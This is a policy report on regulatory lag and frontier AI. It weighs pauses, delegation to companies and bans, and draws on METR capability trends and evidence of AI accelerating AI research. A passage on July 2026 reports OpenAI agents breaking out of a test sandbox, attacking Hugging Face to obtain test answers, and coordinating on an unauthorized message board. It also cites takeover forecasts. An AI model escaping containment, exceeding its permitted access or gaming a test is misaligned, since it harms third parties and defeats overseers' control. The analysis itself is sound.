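# Can regulators keep pace with AGI? Pausing, relying on the leading companies, or stopping

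## What is the problem, and what are the three options?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, including those a company runs only internally. A handful of companies build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Governments have been trying to write rules for AI since the early 2020s, but the models have changed much faster than the rules. By the second half of 2026, leading figures at some of these companies were asking for development to slow down.

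Many of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) instead use "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effects would rival those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. President Trump uses it for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and in November he threatened to have the Securities and Exchange Commission make the name mandatory, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). These differences matter because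 a law that forbids or licenses something has to define it.

Much of the worry about speed comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. In a partial form this is already routine. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the full form, a model would build its successor without human direction, and the successor would do the same. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that recursive self-improvement makes people more likely to lose control of AI systems, so the methods for securing and monitoring them would matter far more than they do now.

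### How a democracy makes a rule

A law on AI goes through the same stages as any other law. In the United States, a member of Congress introduces a bill, and a committee decides whether to take it up. Both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president signs it. The statute often sets out aims and leaves the detail to an agency. The agency publishes a draft rule, collects comments from the public and the industry, and issues a final version with a date for compliance. Enforcement starts only then, and it requires staff who can tell whether a company is complying. A company that objects can sue, and a court can suspend the rule or strike it down. The process in the European Union is similar. The Commission proposes a law, the Parliament and the member states' governments amend and adopt it, and the obligations then often take effect in stages.

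Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The New York Times, gives recent dates for US and EU legislation. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill to require safety testing. Five months later the bill had stalled, and the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee thought a vote on AI legislation unlikely before 2027. The EU proposed its AI Act in early 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT came out, and adopted it in 2024. It appointed the Act's scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026.

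A president can act faster by issuing an executive order, which needs no vote. The White House issued one on AI on June 1, 2026. But such an order mainly directs the government's own agencies, and the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI.

The industry has a chance to influence the result at every one of these stages. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense, and it can be hard to distinguish from ordinary expert advice. On June 2, the day after the executive order, OpenAI published a full framework for federal law, *A blueprint for a federal framework*. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Washington was searching for a federal approach at the time, and a company that would have to obey the rules supplied one. OpenAI wrote in the framework that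 democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said on X that tech companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Companies also attract suspicion when they support regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that critics have accused the company of seeking capture when it argued for rules.

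### The argument that rules will come too late

The argument has four steps.

1. Frontier AI changes faster than a government can write and enforce law.
2. Some of the harm that frontier AI could do is irreversible.
3. A rule that arrives after irreversible harm is too late.
4. So a government that wants to prevent such harm must slow the technology down, rely on the people who understand it, or forbid it.

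Few people dispute that legislatures are slow. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act.

The disagreement is over the pace of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the expectation of a sudden leap to superhuman machines to the science fiction of the 1990s, and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate. Their objection applies more to the most extreme forecasts than to the pace so far. Kornbluh reports that by the end of November 2026, the evaluation group METR had found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI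 was doing more of the work. A legislature can fall behind that pace even if no sudden leap occurs.

Irreversible harm is more contested. A mundane example is publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), because nobody can recall the copies. The extreme case is a system that people can no longer control or switch off. Policymakers tend to dismiss that case as speculative, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, and shifted their attention away from it at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. The commentary approved of the shift for now because other risks were more urgent, but held that officials still needed to understand the threat.

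People inside the companies talk differently. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend.) Such figures are personal judgments that aren't based on a record of past cases, and a reader may discount them steeply. Step 2 would still hold if the chance were much lower, because it requires only that the chance of irreversible harm be too large to leave until afterwards.

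Step 3 is close to true by definition, but it omits that a rule can also come too early. Amodei recalled in the June essay that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say what form the risks would take, and a law written then might have added pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers.

The conclusion is the easiest part to dispute, because it is based on the assumption that governments can't act faster. Several of the writers quoted here think they could, or that they could at least prepare sooner.

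### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' hacking ability, and the models tried to get the answers to the test. Early coverage, such as *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), described two models. But an independent review by METR in late August found that about 700 agents, meaning copies of a model working on their own, had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board.

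No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But in the September essay, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast by an interested party. More immediately, it was unclear whether Europe's AI Act, the most ambitious AI law at the time, covered the breach. The Act largely exempts research and testing before release, and one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

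On July 28, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted their reasoning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

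On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Amodei also called for a slowdown that month. The Trump administration was not persuaded. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause two days after Pachocki's essay, saying that China would not join one. OpenAI had already halted parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach, and by late September it had paused training a second time.

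Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that on September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Trump described to reporters as "self-policing". The signers left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. Through November, the warnings continued and federal policy did not change. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, on "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and Trump, who said while visiting China that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology.

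### Slowing, delegating, stopping

The two sides of this debate use the word "pacing" differently. Legal scholars use "pacing problem" to describe the law's failure to keep up with technology, while Amodei and the company employees use "pacing the frontier" to mean that companies should hold back. This report instead uses "regulatory lag" for the delay between a technological change and enforceable rules that fit it, and "slowdown" for a deliberate choice to develop capabilities more slowly without halting.

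Amodei's September plan is to slow AI development. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

A pause halts some or all frontier development until a set date or until a condition for resuming is met. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which frontier developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. In an early survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

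A stop is a ban with no fixed end date. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a call for one in 2025, and more than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter. The signatories wanted to ban the development of superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. A ban on AGI would go further, since it would also cover systems that only match people. In practice, a pause can amount to a stop if nobody can meet the condition for ending it.

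Delegation means relying mainly on the leading companies or private bodies to set or check safety rules. The September accord is an example. Delegation is appealing because the people who build the models know far more about them than any official does. Winter and Bullock describe a fuller version, which they associate with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer. Government would enforce existing law and otherwise help the industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. They doubt that this could last once AI has serious military uses, for much the same reason that nobody proposes a free market in nuclear weapons.

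A government or an industry can combine these options. Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, a step Anthropic adopted on its own. It then moves to a slowdown among companies in democratic countries, with government help, and ends with an attempt at international agreement. Some legislators have also combined delegation with a slowdown. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted on September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate a slowdown themselves and said such initiatives were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

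A fourth option is to make government faster. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want swift legislation instead of a choice between self-regulation and strict approval before release. Amodei's June essay favored mandatory testing similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's, with power to block a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers, but to hold off on heavy rules until the need is clear. They add that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger before starting will probably act too late.

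## Why does law fall behind technology, and is that always bad?

The complaint that law can't keep up with technology is much older than frontier AI. Writers on AI policy still cite Gary Marchant's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). Marchant, a legal scholar, argued that technology was developing faster and faster while the institutions that might oversee it were, if anything, slowing down. In his view, legislatures often deadlocked, agencies struggled to update their rules, and courts moved very slowly. As a result, some new technologies came under rules written for older ones, and others escaped meaningful oversight.

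Marchant's evidence about technology was a series of growth curves for things like computing power, DNA sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. One of his legal examples, which Andrew Askland describes in the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), concerned smog. Congress tied a set of clean-air requirements to the ozone standard of the day, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. After an update, it would be absurd to enforce the requirements as written. Congress could have avoided that mistake without foreseeing any invention. The growth curves are weaker evidence, because a technology can improve exponentially without creating new legal problems at the same rate.

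### Collingridge's dilemma

Starting earlier often fails to fix regulatory lag, for a reason the British historian of science David Collingridge explained in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) goes through his example of the car in detail. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in gasoline. Today the harms are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too, a problem Collingridge called entrenchment.

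*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) argues that many later writers cite Collingridge's dilemma and skip the rest of his work. He gave other reasons why control gets harder. Competitors can become so fixed on improving one design that none of them explores an alternative. Experts tied to an established technology shield it from criticism. Projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialized infrastructure are slow and expensive to correct. His cases included nuclear power and the space shuttle, but much of the description also fits a frontier AI company with giant data centers.

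Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it at small cost. Croy reasonably objects that this flexibility costs money, and someone who can't foresee air pollution in 1908 can't know how much to spend on monitoring it either. The advice works only if people can predict a little, and usually they can. The effects of the electric car, for example, were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car in 1908.

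That makes the dilemma a matter of degree, as it probably is for AI too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. But it also reports that some of the risks are already causing documented harm, so policymakers have some evidence to work with.

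### Where the time goes

Before a government can enforce a rule against some harm, people have to notice the harm, understand it, agree to act, draft the rule and hire staff. Afterwards they may have to defend the rule in court. Each of these stages can add delay.

People are slow to notice an innovation's harms because of who benefits and who is harmed. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits tend to be immediate and concrete, while the harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and unexpected. Regulation has been slowest and most contentious when something did harm in a new way. Chlorofluorocarbons, for example, were already in large-scale use when Molina and Rowland discovered in the 1970s that they could deplete the ozone layer. The harms of a new engine are easier to predict because it burns fuel, and chemists already know what that emits.

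Understanding takes longer when a few experts dominate a field. Genus and Stirling mention Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Honest scientific disagreement also gets mixed up with advocacy by businesses threatened by new findings. Even when the science is settled, people may disagree about what to do. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the continuing controversy mainly to material and ideological opposition to controls.

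Drafters have to define what a rule covers before they know how the technology will develop. The first proposal for the EU's AI Act, in 2021, did not define general-purpose AI (Tekla Emborg, *The EU's Pacing Problem*, Verfassungsblog, 2023). Agencies also face what administrative lawyers call ossification. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how requirements for cost-benefit analysis, environmental assessment and executive review have accumulated. Agency lawyers now write rules in anticipation of lawsuits, and agencies increasingly avoid making rules at all.

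Agencies also often lack the expertise and money to oversee a new technology, so they turn to industry experts, which gives the industry influence. Enforcement is much harder when inspectors have many places to watch. A country has a limited number of nuclear plants, but millions of people may use a versatile tool in ways its makers never planned. Lawsuits can then take longer than all the other steps combined. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, in 1986, but the Supreme Court did not rule on its meaning until 2021.

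A remedy for one of these delays may do nothing for another. Hiring more inspectors won't settle a scientific dispute, and a quick vote in Congress won't help an agency that can't find anyone to hire. Some of the delay is deliberate, because comment periods and court review give the people affected a chance to object.

### The case for waiting

Dickinson doesn't think lawmakers should try to catch up. He argues that general law already covers most of what people do with new technologies, and that legislatures usually make things worse by adding to it. If a chatbot defames someone, its maker can be liable for a defective design, or for continuing to publish the falsehood after learning of it. Defamation law has never required a person to have written the words. If a self-driving car crashes because of a bad design, product liability applies.

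Courts also have a doctrine for harder cases, in which nobody can trace the fault. Res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a court presume carelessness when that kind of accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness. In 2013 a federal court let litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed, although the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify a precise software bug. Consumer law is similarly flexible. The Federal Trade Commission Act dates from 1914, and the commission now uses it against websites that trick people into buying things.

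Hasty laws can also have unintended effects, and Dickinson's main example is the anti-hacking law. Congress was thinking of criminals who broke into sensitive government and financial systems. In 1996 it extended the law to practically any machine connected to the internet. Once everyone had a computer at work, an employee who checked personal email against company policy was arguably breaking federal law, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading. More recently, Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages. Small platforms struggled most. Dickinson notes that Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply.

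The anti-hacking law is an awkward example for him, though, because he prefers broad wording that courts apply case by case to detailed rules that go out of date. Much of the trouble with the law came from a broad phrase, "exceeds authorized access," whose meaning the courts took decades to settle.

Will Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulators hold a kind of real option. In finance, a real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. It is valuable because a company can learn something before it commits. Rinehart argues that regulators can similarly act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more.

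Suppose a technology has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it will do $100 billion of damage. A rule would prevent the damage but cost $30 billion in lost benefits, and nobody could repeal it. Compared with never acting, passing the rule now is worth 40% of $100 billion, minus $30 billion, or $10 billion. Now suppose that within a year everyone will know whether the technology is harmful, and that if it is, $20 billion of the damage will occur in the meantime. A government that waits will pass the rule only if the technology is harmful. The rule would then prevent the remaining $80 billion of damage at a cost of $30 billion, for a gain of $50 billion. Since there is a 40% chance of this, waiting is worth $20 billion. That is twice the value of acting now, even though waiting allows some harm, because the government probably avoids the cost of a useless rule.

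### When waiting is a mistake

That result depends on the assumptions, and changing them one at a time can reverse it.

| What changes in the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| The year brings no new information | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| If the technology proves harmless, the government can repeal the rule after a year, when it has cost $10 billion | $22 billion | $20 billion |
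| Opposition halves the chance of passing the rule next year | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| All the damage occurs within the year | $10 billion | $0 |

Collingridge would have rejected the whole table because he thought nobody could assign such probabilities early in a technology's life. But the table still shows what the two sides have to argue about.

Waiting helps only if somebody is producing the missing information, which isn't guaranteed for AI. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points out that alignment research itself lags behind capabilities, so a year's delay might leave regulators with more powerful systems and no better understanding of them. The government also has to be able to act later. Collingridge called time a "powerful closer of options," and Askland warns that once a technology becomes "locked in" to other systems, lawmakers may struggle to impose a better design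 even if everyone can see that it was better. Companies and customers who depend on the technology will also fight changes to it.

The last row of the table matters most for AGI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* is fairly optimistic about regulatory lag in general. Industrial democracies started cleaning up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, and they largely caught up. But the article counts this as success only if no sudden environmental collapse or irreversible damage occurs in the meantime.

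Rinehart argues that people who say the risks are too high to wait underestimate existing tools. He counts over 500 federal documents that already bear on AI, including regulations and standards. He considers detection more important than prevention for existential risks. But detection helps only if there is enough time between the warning and the harm, and if someone has the authority and skill to look. A government would have to arrange that authority and skill in advance, so his argument supports passing some law early. Dickinson's reliance on the courts has a similar limit. A court can make a company pay for a defamatory chatbot, but few companies could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and compensation can't help people who have died.

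Adam Thierer is more relaxed about regulatory lag. In a 2018 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he accepts that it is real and attributes it to technologies that build on one another, consumers who quickly come to expect more, and a government that has grown dysfunctional. But he complains that scholars who want early control rarely provide a detailed plan for it, and he expects society to adapt and "muddle through," as it has before. The history of most technologies supports him. Still, muddling through is trial and error, which works only when people survive the errors and can correct them.

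Early caution also has a decent record. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes civil aviation and nuclear power as well-managed risks, even though experts could never reliably calculate the chance of a disaster. Engineers and operators compensated with several layers of safeguards. In the 1970s, scientists paused some early experiments in recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources) while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed, though the article acknowledges that this might have been luck.

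These precautions were easier to impose because there were few facilities or researchers to control, and hardly anyone with influence opposed strict safety in principle. Public funding gave governments further leverage over the DNA research. Frontier AI is only partly similar. A handful of companies train the most capable models, which should make training easier to supervise than many technologies. But most of the money is private, and the companies and governments involved disagree about how much control is necessary. AI also has many uses outside the laboratory, and the article lists it among the technologies too diverse and loosely defined to regulate well as a single thing.

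The argument for restraint is therefore strongest where the harm is familiar and a court can compensate the victim, as with scams, defamation and most car accidents, and weakest where one mistake could do permanent harm. The same model may pose both kinds of risk, so a government could reasonably leave chatbot defamation to the courts while acting early to prevent a loss of control over AI.

### Soft law as a compromise

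The usual proposal for governing in the meantime is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that courts can't directly enforce but that may still create real obligations. Marchant argued for it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). About 15 years earlier, he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021, the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology.

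Soft law is easier to revise or abandon than a statute, and it can apply across borders. Governments often write it themselves, so it isn't the same as self-regulation. More than a dozen governments had issued guidelines for autonomous vehicles, and Marchant thought companies might follow such standards to avoid formal regulation. Other institutions can add pressure to comply. The top academic journals publish stem cell research only if the researchers show they followed agreed standards. If a company ignores an established set of principles, courts may hold it liable for the resulting damage, and insurers may refuse to cover its liability.

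Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programs on AI and analyzed them against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that the program would do what it promised. The more effective approaches tended to have credible indirect enforcement and a reputation for legitimacy.

Marchant concedes that AI is a hard case. Outsiders struggle to see how the systems work, and technical barriers make it difficult for the public to help set standards. Companies also follow guidelines most readily when they gain from doing so, perhaps because their products will then work with other companies' products. AI guidelines may instead require them to give up profits, as in Marchant's example of not using AI to manipulate people. Delaying a frontier model while competitors release theirs could cost a company far more. AI companies also don't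 depend on journal editors the way stem cell researchers do.

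## How fast is frontier AI moving compared with lawmaking?

Marchant based much of his case on growth curves. The curve people now cite for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It shows that the length of the software tasks models can complete has risen exponentially since 2019.

### What METR measures

METR gives each model a "50% time horizon", the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time. It measures length by how long a human expert needs for the task, not how long the model runs.

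METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. For most tasks, contractors who average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity work as quickly as they can, and METR takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

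A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do any two hours of office work. The test tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the contractors start with as little background as a new hire. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

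METR (2026) estimated the long-run doubling time at 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, when it enlarged its set of tasks in January. Growth since 2023 has been faster, with a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158) in METR's current fit, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The figures for single models are much less certain. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in mid-January that the best model at the end of 2026 would reach 24 hours, but by early March that guess already looked much too low. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

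### Five years of doublings

Five years is a realistic time for a major law to take. The EU's AI Act took slightly longer from first proposal to the appointment of its scientific panel. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow in five years, and in two years for a much faster law, if the trend held. The seven-month and four-month rows use commonly quoted round numbers, and the other two use METR's estimates.

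| Doubling time | Doublings in 60 months | Growth in 60 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.6 | about 380-fold | about 11-fold |
| 196.5 days (long-run trend) | 9.3 | about 630-fold | about 13-fold |
| 129 days (trend since 2023) | 14.2 | about 18,000-fold | about 51-fold |
| 4 months | 15 | about 33,000-fold | 64-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time become very large differences in growth over five years. The confidence interval around the 129-day estimate alone implies between 3,000-fold and 190,000-fold growth.

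The larger numbers also have little practical meaning. Starting from 12 hours, 630-fold growth gives a task that would take one person almost four years of full-time work. Growth of 18,000-fold gives a task that would take more than a century, so nobody could measure how long a person takes to do it.

Even over shorter periods, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Metavert also reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

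The trend has held up better. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about five months of progress at the recent pace.

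How quickly a law goes out of date depends on what it requires, so it isn't proportional to any of these numbers. A duty to test new models before release still applies as models get stronger, but a rule that names a particular test or score may be obsolete within a year. The numbers are more useful for judging short delays. For example, by the time the testing bill that Trahan and Obernolte drafted in April had sat in Congress for five months, the time horizon had probably more than doubled.

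### AI that speeds up AI research

The table assumes a constant doubling time, but that time may shorten because AI models, unlike cars, help build their successors. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

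From August to October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their rate over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

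METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. But Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders can partly check the index, but they have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust.

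Anthropic made a similar estimate in its public August report, putting the speed-up in its research at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

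*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger increase in research work. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on how efficiently the company's methods use it. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of two to three times as fast.

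Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labor, so two to three times the output requires four to nine times the labor. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster. Cotra's final, very uncertain guess is that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally estimate about twelve times, but this supports that guess less than it seems to. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

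Anthropic's speed-up may simply be a one-time boost that OpenAI got a year earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. A one-time boost would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the current pace are redacted, so the cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself.

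### Where models still fall short as researchers

In November, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six recent models real tasks from the group and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index. METR's figure of 1.9 is based on Anthropic's version of that index, so a faster rise on it may be weak evidence of better research ability.

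In METR's newest study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks. The models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI also found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because correct answers are easy to verify.

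All of this is consistent with a twofold speed-up, because a model that writes code and runs experiments can save researchers a great deal of time without having a good idea of its own. But the tests are evidence against the claim that full recursive self-improvement has begun. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". In its review of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

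### Risk before release

Most product law applies once a company sells something. That works for a car, which can't hurt many people while it sits in the factory. But a frontier model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. It can break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, or a foreign government can steal it. The company can also use it to build a more powerful successor, so by the time an official examines the released model, the successor is the greater risk.

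Companies can have much stronger models than the ones they sell. Axios reported that within a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, still unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

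A legislature that relies on public information would be late to see that AI progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see the old trend continuing, with one jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only in a chart that includes Anthropic's internal models.

Law can regulate what happens inside a company, as it already does for laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. Kornbluh reports that a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release "or broad internal use". Another idea is to make companies wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Either rule would need a workable definition of internal use, since a few researchers with a powerful model and a lot of computing power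 might be enough to build the next one. It would also need inspectors with access to unannounced systems.

### Developers find out afterwards

A developer chooses the data and computing power for a model but learns what it can do mainly by testing it after training. The results depend partly on how the test is run. METR tries different software setups to get the best performance from each model, checks whether the model had enough computing time, and looks for cheating. This typically takes at least one to two weeks. By the summer of 2026, METR still hadn't published time horizons for several major models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

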